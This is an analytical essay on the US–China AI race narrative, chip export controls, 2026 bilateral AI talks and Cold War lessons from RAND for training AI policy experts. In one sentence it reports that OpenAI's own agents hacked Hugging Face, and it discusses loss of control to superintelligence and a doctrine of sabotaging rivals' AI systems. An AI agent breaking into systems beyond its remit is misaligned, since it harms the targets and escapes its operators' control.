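1. Somebody will build AGI soon.
2. AGI can do AI research, so progress will then speed up sharply.
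3. A small lead in time will therefore become a large lead in ability.
4. The leader can turn that ability into military and economic power before the rival catches up.
5. So the United States must get there first and slow China down.

To illustrate the third step, suppose that some measure of AI ability doubles every four months and that the United States is 12 weeks ahead of China. Its systems are then about 1.6 times as capable as China's. If automated AI research cuts the doubling time to two weeks, the same 12-week lead amounts to six doublings, and the American systems are 64 times as capable. People who expect a sudden acceleration therefore worry about gaps that others regard as trivial.

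Two essays from 2024 took the argument to a wide audience. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", which he credited to a RAND draft, in which a group of democracies would develop AI quickly while denying rivals the chips to do the same. As Transformer describes it, authoritarian countries could then share the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, and would otherwise face a far stronger military alliance. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the survival of the free world was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

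The second and fourth steps are the doubtful ones. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that AI research will probably run into diminishing returns, as most technologies do, and into shortages of hardware and electricity. If so, the doubling time might fall only a little, and China would catch up soon after its own systems began to improve themselves. Nobody has observed the whole process, so the fast and slow versions are both forecasts. But a policy that depends on the fast version needs some evidence for it, and the historical pattern that Arbel and Tokson cite is evidence for the slow one.

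The fourth step requires a government to act within the 12 weeks. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin doubts that the United States could. The US military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for classified work, and he cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a model that was 20 months old. Graylin has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, so he has reasons to prefer trade to confrontation. The certification delays are still an obstacle, though a government that thought it was about to win or lose everything would presumably waive its own rules.

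Nuclear weapons make a decisive advantage even harder to achieve. Arbel and Tokson point out that much of China's nuclear force is not connected to any network that an AI system could attack. They also warn that a country about to lose its ability to retaliate might strike first with what it has. In the 1950s, RAND's analysts made the same argument about bombers on open airfields. If the argument is correct, a country that visibly approaches decisive advantage endangers itself as well as its rival.

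### A race that calls for selling chips

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI, which had required companies to report on safety. That same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that could work through problems step by step. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said R1 proved the race was very competitive and that Biden's order had hamstrung American companies.

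Trump's advisers still spoke of a "race" but defined winning differently. Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, and he thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own chips. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. The administration promised in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove regulatory barriers and to win "global dominance" partly through exports.

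Two administrations started from the premise of a race with China but drew opposite conclusions about chips. The United States should keep its chips from China if AGI is near and decisive, but sell them if AI is an ordinary industry in which market share counts. The premise of a race does not show which of these is right, and companies could use it to justify almost anything they wanted. OpenAI's comments on the plan mentioned China more than 30 times, according to Transformer, and cited the competition as a reason to relax copyright rules on training data.

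The race also became an argument for accepting more risk. When Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, ordered AI into military systems, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means that a system does what people intend. People who feared an AI catastrophe had helped make the case for urgency, but they could not control how others used it.

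### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the Chinese lag range from a few months to many years because they measure different things.

| What is compared | Where China stands | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| General ability of the best models | Two to three months behind, down from 12 to 14 | Graylin |
| Time to reproduce a new method | About four months, from OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) to DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) | Arbel and Tokson |
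| Use through OpenRouter, a service for reaching many companies' models, April 2026 | Four of the six most-used models are Chinese | Graylin |
| Chips and chipmaking equipment | One or two generations behind | Graylin |
| China's whole range of home-made AI chips | "Probably many years behind" | Scott Bessent, US treasury secretary |

Graylin gives no source for his estimate of a two-to-three-month lag, so readers can't tell which tests it is based on. He also says that the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year of 2026 scored within a few per cent of American ones at the time of release, which is when they compare best. If a Chinese company releases a model every four months, and each one matches what the Americans had three months earlier, the lag is three months on release day and seven months just before the next release, and an advocate can accurately cite either figure.

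The comparison of o1 and R1 shows how quickly a method can spread. OpenAI kept its technique secret, but releasing o1 showed competitors that training a model to reason at length would work. This is only one case, and DeepSeek may have started before o1 came out in September 2024. The usage figures mostly reflect price. Chinese models cost about a tenth as much as American ones, so developers can prefer them even when they are weaker. OpenRouter's figures also exclude people who use a company's own app.

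The chip figures may be a better guide to the next few years than the model scores, since a company needs many chips both to train a model and to run it for customers. Bessent gave his estimate on 20 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. His department had just helped write new chip restrictions, so he had reason to present China as weak in chips. Graylin, who wants looser controls, agrees that China is behind in chips.

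Even a precise figure for the lag would not establish the Chinese government's aims. A three-month lag could result from a state-led sprint or from many private companies copying each other and competing for customers, which is how Graylin describes the Chinese industry.

### What the Chinese government wants from AI

China's main public document on AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through industry to raise growth and cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, mentions general AI only to say that China will "explore development paths" towards it. China's top economic planning body has compared AI with steam engines, electricity and the internet.

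Translation adds to the confusion, because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that outthinks people. An American who finds the term in a Chinese plan may read more into it than the author meant.

A government can hide its aims, so what it does with computing power is better evidence than its stated plans. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of chips in a few places, so a national AGI project would require the Chinese state to bring its computing power together. Transformer reports no concerted effort to do this. Beijing has also required Chinese companies to get approval before buying Nvidia's H200 chip, which Washington now lets them buy under licence. In spring 2026, Graylin cited remarks by the US commerce secretary suggesting that China had bought none, and in November Bessent still spoke of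 a "paucity" of orders.

A government sprinting toward AGI would probably buy every good chip it could get, so China's refusal of American chips is some of the best evidence that it isn't sprinting. But Chinese leaders may want AGI badly and still prefer to wait for Chinese chips, because Washington could cut off the American ones at any time. The refusal is still evidence that they don't expect a decisive result within a year or two.

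The companies are more ambitious than the state. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. But their companies spend far less than American ones, according to Transformer, which compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft put into OpenAI. This comparison is a little unfair, because Alibaba can pay for AI research from its other businesses. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, thinks true AGI must be able to act in the physical world and doubts that larger language models will achieve it.

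The evidence suggests that the Chinese state is not sprinting to build AGI, but the United States may still have something to fear. The American government isn't building AGI either, and the progress so far has come from private companies. A Chinese company could do the same without a state programme, and Graylin accepts that the Chinese state can direct its companies when it thinks a vital interest is at stake. He writes that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's methods until the company became famous in January 2025. An American adviser should therefore ask how fast Beijing could start a sprint, as well as whether it has started one.

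### The case that the race is a harmful fiction

Transformer quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh calling the story of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He thinks it misdescribes China but could become self-fulfilling. If American officials act as if they are in a race, Chinese officials may conclude that they need to race too.

The law professors Arbel and Tokson explain the mechanism with the security dilemma from international relations, in which one country takes a step it considers defensive, another sees a threat and responds, and the first takes the response as proof that it was right to worry. There are some signs of this. The controls have pushed China to develop its own chips faster. A Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said that the opening line of Trump's Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, made it harder for people in China to argue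 for safety rules. The mention of general AI in China's new Five-Year Plan might be another sign, although China could have included it because the technology had improved.

Arbel and Tokson also deny that the competition has a finish line. The Americans won the Moon race by getting there first, but a country with the best AI model in March may not have it in June. Arbel and Tokson conclude that the only lasting victory would be to conquer the rival or frighten it into permanent submission, and that officials who want this should say so. Amodei more or less said so in his essay, since his strategy ends with authoritarian states either changing their systems or facing overwhelming force. Most politicians who talk about winning have not said what would happen afterwards.

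Their most original argument is that the leader helps the other side by speeding up, because doing so creates more to copy. American companies publish papers, lose staff to competitors and release models that others can study. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, in order to train their own models on the answers.

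Graylin disagrees with them on this point. He thinks copying explains little of China's progress, because researchers in China write more than 40% of the world's AI papers and American companies copy each other too. The disagreement matters for anyone who wants the United States to slow down, because a slowdown would also slow Chinese companies once they had caught up if they mainly follow, but would let them overtake American companies if they can lead.

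Graylin's own case rests partly on game theory. He says Washington treats AI as a prisoners' dilemma played once. He prefers to compare it to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who pursues the stag alone gets nothing. Graylin thinks the United States is doing this by chasing superintelligence, while China catches the hares, which stand for everyday AI.

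Graylin's comparison to a stag hunt assumes what he needs to prove. Under the game's rules, one hunter can't catch a stag alone, but people who believe in decisive strategic advantage think one country can build superintelligence alone. Graylin also recommends starting with cooperation and then copying the other side's last move. That can work well over many rounds because each side can punish cheating later, but there is no later round if whoever builds AGI first ends the game. Game theory can't supply the assumptions that its answers depend on, as RAND's staff saw in the 1940s.

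The best-supported harm is to safety in the United States, where companies and senators have cited China to argue against state laws, safety tests and any pause. Graylin notes that China regulates its AI companies heavily and reviews models before the public can use them, so the claim that any rule would let an unregulated rival win is false.

### The case for the controls

A supporter of the chip controls can accept much of this criticism, because the case for the controls doesn't depend on China racing to develop AI or on permanent American dominance.

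Chips are much harder to copy than ideas. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads have lasted for decades, such as the one in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method for printing the finest circuits, which depends on enormous investment and on skills that nobody can download. If AI methods leak within months, the case for racing is weaker, but the leaks also strengthen the case for chip controls, because chips are one of the few things a government can withhold.

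The controls also guard against a later change in Chinese policy. If Beijing decided on a sprint in 2028, it could not produce years' worth of advanced chips in a few months, so the United States would have time to notice and respond. Graylin, who wants narrower controls, concedes that in a conflict they might give the military and allies time to prepare. He adds that officials may have secret intelligence that justifies more than the public evidence does. Outsiders heard the same about the missile gap, but the secret evidence was weaker than they supposed.

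A lead may even make agreement easier. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump has more room to approve talks with Beijing because he is confident that the US is ahead. A government that thought it was losing would be less willing to discuss limits.

Critics reply that the lag has shrunk even as the controls have tightened, but Chinese companies might have closed the gap sooner with more chips. A better objection is that the controls may increase the risk they are meant to insure against. Each new restriction gives Beijing another reason to think that Washington regards AI as decisive, and to build a chip industry that Washington can't restrict. Once China had that industry, the controls would give the United States no bargaining power. Whether this risk outweighs any delay from the controls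 depends on how long China needs to make competitive chips. Bessent's estimate of "many years" favours the controls more than Graylin's estimate of one or two generations.

Bessent also made a weaker argument when he told CNBC in November that any attack using AI comes from Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American companies to stay ahead (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). But in September, after OpenAI's own agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, he blamed OpenAI's management.

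### Calls to slow down and talks with Beijing

Some of the people who had urged the United States to win changed their tone in 2026. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. He committed Anthropic to bringing in outside evaluators whether or not other companies did the same. Altman said he agreed about the pace.

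In January 2025, Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War." By then head of AI at Meta, he published an essay on 22 November 2026 about the danger of losing control to superintelligence. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as finding it "hard to imagine" that people would stay in charge of systems a thousand times smarter than themselves. He wanted researchers to leave what he called the default path. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, reposted the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development.

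Such statements show that the same person can believe in a race and fear the technology. But a company can make them without giving anything up. Bessent made this point for the government in September, when he said the companies could slow down whenever they liked, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報. One company acting alone could do so, but his remark leaves out the reason companies give for not slowing down, which is that their competitors would carry on.

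By then the two governments had begun to talk. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade negotiations. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and Beijing confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

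If AI agents from one country accidentally broke into the other's power grid, officials could use the channel to explain quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. Its value depends on details that the governments had not published, such as what counts as an incident and who answers the call. On 10 November Bessent said that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) points out that he did not say whether the incident channel was working.

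Six days later the Commerce Department announced that it would require licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from renting those chips in foreign data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* says the rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's Treasury helped write the rule, so Bessent was tightening the controls while in charge of the AI talks. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

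Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement. Chinese state media reported that Xi told Trump AI must always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026), but that is a much looser commitment. Trump told reporters after the summit that the two countries would have joint guardrails and that "whoever wins SI wins".

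The US and Chinese governments set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 1 December China's commerce ministry accused Washington of trying to suppress Chinese AI, citing the limits on overseas computing power and new sanctions on Chinese start-ups (Global Times, *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*). Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. A working incident channel would achieve less than a treaty, but the two governments could have one without first agreeing on whether they are in a race.

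## What the record implies for training AI policy experts

In 2022 Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, read Ellsberg's memoir of RAND and recognised his own colleagues in the AI risk community, the loose network of researchers and policy experts who try to stop AI from causing a catastrophe. They had long warned against racing to build AI, but Belfield worried that they would one day persuade their own government to start a race.

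### The likeness Belfield saw

RAND's analysts believed they knew more about the danger than the generals, Congress or the president did, which Ellsberg called "an enlivening burden". People came and went from the building at all hours. In Ellsberg's first meeting, where he was only supposed to take notes, he offered an opinion and Herman Kahn told him he was absolutely wrong. Ellsberg was delighted and felt he had found a home. He later told a former teacher that he would gladly have worked there without pay.

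Belfield had heard people who worked on AI risk say the same things, including that they would work for free and saw no point in a pension. He also recognised the blunt arguments, the sense of secret insight and the lack of diversity. People facing a real emergency would also work late, so none of this makes a group wrong. But if the members of such a group agree on a mistake, few people can correct them, because they most respect criticism from each other.

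Belfield feared a mistaken sprint, a crash programme against a rival who isn't running one. In his scenario, well-meaning experts come to believe in an "AGI gap", meaning that a rival has more than perhaps a 10% chance of building AGI first. They then call for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and at its peak took 0.4% of American GDP. Belfield put the modern equivalent at about $84 billion a year. He thought the most likely version was an American project prompted by fear of a Chinese one. If China wasn't sprinting, the American project would mainly bring AGI forward before anyone had made it safe.

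The Manhattan Project was also Belfield's first example of the mistake. Leo Szilard and other physicists urged the United States to build the bomb because they thought Germany was building one. In June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme, partly because his advisers expected it to take three or four years. Belfield's second example was the missile gap, though that scare seems to have affected how many ICBMs the United States bought more than how soon it got them.

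Belfield drew three lessons. Experts should be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before they call for a sprint. Signs can include leading researchers who stop publishing, or large concentrations of computing power. Experts should also be wary of secrecy. Ellsberg wrote that "my clearances had been my undoing", because secret estimates had kept him busy with the wrong problem. Finally, experts should keep their power to refuse. The United States could not have built the bomb without its physicists, and Belfield thinks a sprint to AGI would need leading AI researchers just as much.

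The lesson about confidence is harder to follow than it sounds. The version of the argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says the physicists were "surely right" to press for the bomb in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany. But nobody could have been highly confident that Germany was sprinting toward a bomb, so a physicist who followed Belfield's rule would not have pressed for one. The two positions are consistent only if experts may start on thin evidence but must then keep looking for better evidence.

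People who have given years to a project don't easily leave it when the reason for it disappears. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, resigned after learning in late 1944 that there was no German bomb programme to deter. By Ellsberg's account, officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why. He was the only scientist to leave for this reason, although others at Los Alamos could have known as much as he did.

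### What two chosen cases can show

One reader objected that Belfield had picked two stories in which people overrated a rival. Belfield did mention examples of the opposite mistake, but they didn't affect his lessons. For instance, American officials had expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in 1949. Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts from the missile competition support the same objection, because most of them were too low.

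Belfield replied that he had not tried to find out which mistake was more common. He wanted to give people a memorable warning, so that someone about to support a sprint would stop and ask, "wait am I in an Ellsberg situation?"

This is a good defence of a cautionary tale, but it limits what the tale can prove. An adviser should usually believe the alarm if rivals really were sprinting in 18 of 20 such scares, but usually shouldn't if they were sprinting in one of three. Belfield's two cases are consistent with either record.

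They also leave out the stakes. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a probability *p* that the rival is sprinting. A sprint is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

where *L* is how much a sprint helps if the rival is sprinting too, and *C* is how much harm it does if the rival isn't. If *p* is 10%, *L* must be more than nine times as large as *C*. If better intelligence lowers *p* to 2%, *L* must be more than 49 times as large.

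Someone who thinks that the loser of an AGI race loses forever can pass either test, so intelligence about the rival may never change his mind. But someone who thinks that rushed AGI could kill everyone should make *C* about as large as *L*. A sprint then makes sense only if the rival is more likely than not to be sprinting. A real race between two careless builders would also lower *L*. Belfield did not put his argument this way, but this reasoning shows why it would be so odd for the AI risk community to support a sprint.

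### The experts who helped limit the arms race

A government that had kept the strategists out would also have lost their best work, which was on arms control. In 1960 the journal *Daedalus* published a special issue on the subject. Three books followed in 1961, one by Hedley Bull, one by Schelling and Morton Halperin, and a collection edited by Donald Brennan. All four had links to a joint Harvard–MIT seminar, and many of its members went into government.

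Their central idea was that hostile countries could make war less likely by limiting particular weapons, without first becoming friends or giving up their other weapons. The most surprising application was to missile defence. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and a defence that can stop 150. If one side fires all its missiles first, 850 get through. If those destroy 850 of the victim's missiles, the victim can fire back only 150, and the attacker's defence stops them all. This kind of defence is therefore most useful to the side that shoots first. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defended sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site.

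*The emergence of cooperation* (1992), by the political scientist Emanuel Adler, traces how the idea of arms control moved from academic seminars into a treaty. Adler calls the arms controllers an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts on a subject who share beliefs about cause and effect and want the same policy. The American government chose their ideas as the basis for negotiations, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union. Leaders had to rely on the experts' theories because they had no experience of nuclear war between superpowers. Governments have no experience with AGI either, so today's experts have a similar opportunity to help or mislead them.

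Many of the arms controllers had helped raise the alarm. Jerome Wiesner had directed the staff of the Gaither study, and Adler quotes him as saying that its conclusions convinced him no government could really protect Americans in a nuclear war. He then took up disarmament on Eisenhower's science advisory committee, on which Herbert York also served. The community was always divided. Some scientists who wanted full disarmament accepted arms control as a temporary measure. Most senior officers found the theories odd because they seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not aim at Soviet forces.

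Some readers have taken the arms controllers as a model for the people Belfield was warning. *Linkpost the emergence of cooperation* recommends Adler's article to members of effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good, many of whom work on AI risk. It describes the arms controllers as similar to them in many ways. This comparison and Belfield's can both be right, since some of the alarmed analysts were also arms controllers.

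Adler's history shows that the experts had the idea before governments adopted it. It doesn't show that the treaty depended on them, because politicians may have picked the theory that suited what they already wanted. Wilson's evidence of the arms controllers' ties to weapons laboratories is another reason not to idealise them. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* applies Adler's idea to American and Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s. Scientists and strategists supported several joint programmes, but many of them faltered, which suggests that expert support isn't enough unless governments also want to cooperate.

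The other argument for training experts is that officials will get advice from somebody regardless. Without trained civilians, Eisenhower and Kennedy would have heard mainly from the armed services, each with a budget to defend. Officials today would hear about AI mainly from companies that sell chips or models if there were no trained experts. An official who understands neither chips nor models can't tell when a company is right about the effects of a rule and when it is protecting its sales.

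Training does not make anyone disinterested, though. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of asking society to accept risks because of a "purported AI arms race" and speculative dangers. It treats how much harm people should accept as a question for democratic debate. Rapoport had said much the same about whose deaths count. The paper also credits the first risk analyses of nuclear systems, made during the Cold War, with setting limits on acceptable risk that engineers still apply to dangerous and military systems. Governments have not agreed on such limits for AI.

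### Seven safeguards tested on the Cold War

Belfield and the Bulletin treat better intelligence about the rival as the main safeguard. The Cold War cases suggest six others. No historian has tested all seven side by side, so the judgments below are inferences from individual cases.

| Safeguard | Where it helped | Where it failed or nobody tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Better evidence on the rival | Satellites and a spy ended the missile gap in 1961 | Most of the Gaither panel never saw the U-2 evidence |
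| Probable estimates instead of worst cases | The September 1961 forecast was close | The February 1960 forecast was at least 35 times too high |
| Competing teams | The Hyland panel lowered its view of Soviet missiles in 1959 and 1961 | Team B's organisers chose one side only |
| Open publication | Green could attack Kahn's assumptions | The Gaither report leaked in part and stayed secret until 1973 |
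| Funding independent of the client | Nobody tried it fully | RAND's Vietnam budget grew after Gouré praised air power |
| Protected dissent | Gouré's critics at RAND could report their own findings | Officials silenced Rotblat; Johnson heard Ball and overruled him |
| A stopping rule set in advance | No government adopted one | The bombing of North Vietnam |

Better evidence did the most good, but it works only on people who are willing to believe it. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and it did. Soviet leaders wrongly assumed that the Americans would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning them. Partly for that reason, the Soviets violated the treaty and built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

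Estimates of what an adversary will probably build can be far off, but people can check them afterwards. In 1960, analysts switched from estimating what the Soviets could build to what they probably would build, and still guessed far too high. If the true number of missiles is four, a forecast of 140 to 200 is wrong, but an upper limit of 500 isn't. Wohlstetter could show that the Pentagon later guessed too low only because it had published forecasts with a range and a date. AI experts who write that China "could" reach AGI by some year give nobody a way to check the claim.

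A fair version of Team B would have needed a second, equally eminent outside panel that suspected the estimates were too high, but nobody set one up. The Hyland panel had an easier job, because it studied missile tests and did not have to judge Soviet ambitions. It also met again when there was new evidence. A government could ask one team to argue that China is sprinting on AI and another to argue that it isn't, and require each to say at the start what it expects to see within a year.

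Expert advice is more open than it was in the 1950s, when RAND kept what it told the Air Force confidential. Anyone can read Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers that RAND helped commission. In one of them, Sarah Kreps makes a case that speeding up AGI could strengthen strategic stability. Critics can attack her reasoning directly, whereas in 1957 they had only newspaper reports of what the Gaither panel had said. But the intelligence behind a published argument can stay secret, and a government that acts on secret evidence about China will still be hard to contradict.

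RAND's record of independence from its funders is mixed, as its advice on Polaris and its work on Vietnam show. AI experts paid by a foundation don't depend on the Pentagon or chip companies for money, but they may depend on the foundation's view of the danger, and a funder with no view is hard to find. Having several funders who disagree with each other would protect them better, but the main strategists of the 1950s had no such arrangement.

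George Ball's dissent is the most discouraging case because he had access to the president and kept his job, but still failed to persuade him. In a memorandum from the summer of 1965, which Famous Trials reprints with the Pentagon Papers, Ball warned Johnson that heavy American casualties would begin a "well-nigh irreversible process", after which the United States could not stop short of complete victory without national humiliation. He thought humiliation was the more likely result, "even after we have paid terrible costs", and the war went much as he had said. Protecting dissenters gets their objections on record, but for Ball's to have any force, someone would have had to make Johnson write down what he would accept as proof that Ball was right.

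A stopping rule does that. Schelling reportedly advised giving the bombing a few weeks, but it lasted three years and eight months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. When the first aircraft struck, the magazine reports, the White House denied that its policy had changed. That is one reason a stopping rule was unlikely, since the White House couldn't announce an end date for a policy it said hadn't begun.

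A government might start an AI sprint under a rule that ends it after a year unless intelligence agencies find that China has pooled its computing power on a stated scale. An outside panel would judge the evidence, and officials who ignored the panel would have to do so openly. Rotblat is the only person in these cases who behaved as if he had such a rule. He had joined the Manhattan Project to stop a German bomb, so he left when he learned there wasn't one.

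### What a course could teach

RAND's analysts were already among the best-trained people in the country, so more training of the same kind is unlikely to prevent the same mistakes. Most of the seven safeguards depend on institutions, and a course can't provide a second funder, access to secret evidence or a president who listens.

The Cold War record can teach some forecasting habits. A teacher could give students the evidence that American agencies had in August 1960 and ask them to estimate, with probabilities, how many ICBMs the Soviets would have in mid-1961. Most would probably guess far above the actual number, which was four. A class that stopped there would learn to guess low, as American forecasters did over the next decade. The same students should therefore also get the evidence from April 1965, just before the Soviet build-up that McNamara failed to foresee. After both exercises,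 they would at least know that they can be wrong in either direction.

Brodie's complaint that his colleagues knew too little history and politics is also relevant to training AI policy experts. An expert on the AI race with China should be able to read Chinese plans in Chinese.

The power to refuse is harder to teach because it depends on people's circumstances. An analyst will find it much easier to resign, or to tell his employer that the rival isn't racing, if he has another job to go to and friends who won't think less of him. He is less likely to have either if his fellowship, first job and social life all come from one small network. Programmes that place AI experts in government would protect their graduates' judgement by helping them build careers outside the field as well.

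### Where the comparison breaks down

According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, experts and officials regularly compare the arrival of superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field, to that of nuclear weapons. The comparison is more useful for studying how advisers go wrong than for predicting what AI will do, and it has at least four weaknesses.

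The first difference from the Cold War is that private companies build AI. The missile gap led to more missiles because a government ordered them, and it could have ordered fewer. American AI companies are already competing with each other, so they would have reason to hurry even if China had no AI industry. An adviser who shows that the Chinese state isn't rushing to build AI therefore removes only one argument for speed. A researcher who wants to slow development also has to refuse an employer before he can refuse a government.

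Many AI advisers also warn against speed, whereas RAND's analysts in 1958 mostly wanted the United States to hurry. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that if Chinese planners thought the United States was about to build superintelligence, they might attack its data centres and chip factories rather than accept permanent subordination.

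Other advisers want to turn a similar threat into doctrine. Dan Hendrycks, who leads the non-profit Center for AI Safety, wrote a paper with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had both earlier pressed Washington to compete with China. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that they propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", modelled on mutual assured destruction, under which a country that tries to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage its systems.

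Such a doctrine would make a mistaken estimate more dangerous than it was in 1957. The error about Soviet missiles led the United States to buy weapons, but a government that wrongly concluded its rival was close to superintelligence, and saw sabotage as the remedy, might attack. So even an adviser who opposes racing needs to judge the rival's progress accurately.

AI abilities are also partly public. No American outside the government could count Soviet missiles, but anyone can test a Chinese model that its maker has released. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is gloomier, citing the engineer Missy Cummings, who thinks that AI advances are easy to fake and that rivals may waste great sums trying to match them. A company can't fake a released model's answers to new questions for long, but her warning does apply to military systems that no outsider has used. A government has as much room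 to bluff about those as Khrushchev had about his missiles.

Even good public evidence goes out of date. In 2022 the Bulletin dismissed talk of an "AI gap," citing American and allied strength in chips, research and talent, including the 85% of Chinese PhD students in the United States who stay after graduating. If Graylin's estimate for 2026 is even roughly right, an adviser who last checked the evidence in 2022 would have missed how far Chinese models had caught up.

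The last difference is the hazard of the technology itself. An ICBM that the United States didn't need was expensive and carried some risk of accident, but it stayed in its silo unless somebody fired it. If the people who fear loss of control are right, AGI that a country builds by mistake could do harm even without an enemy. The bomb's inventors faced a question of this kind only briefly. One reason Belfield gives for Hitler's decision is that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not rule out that a nuclear reaction would set fire to the atmosphere. That worry ended once the bombs had worked, but each more capable AI system raises the question again.

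This makes the AI adviser's job harder than RAND's. If Ellsberg and his colleagues had been right about the Soviet missiles, most of their advice about protecting the bombers would have been right too. An AI expert could prove that China is rushing its AI programme and still give bad advice by recommending that the United States do the same. The expert would also have to show that two rushed programmes are safer than one.
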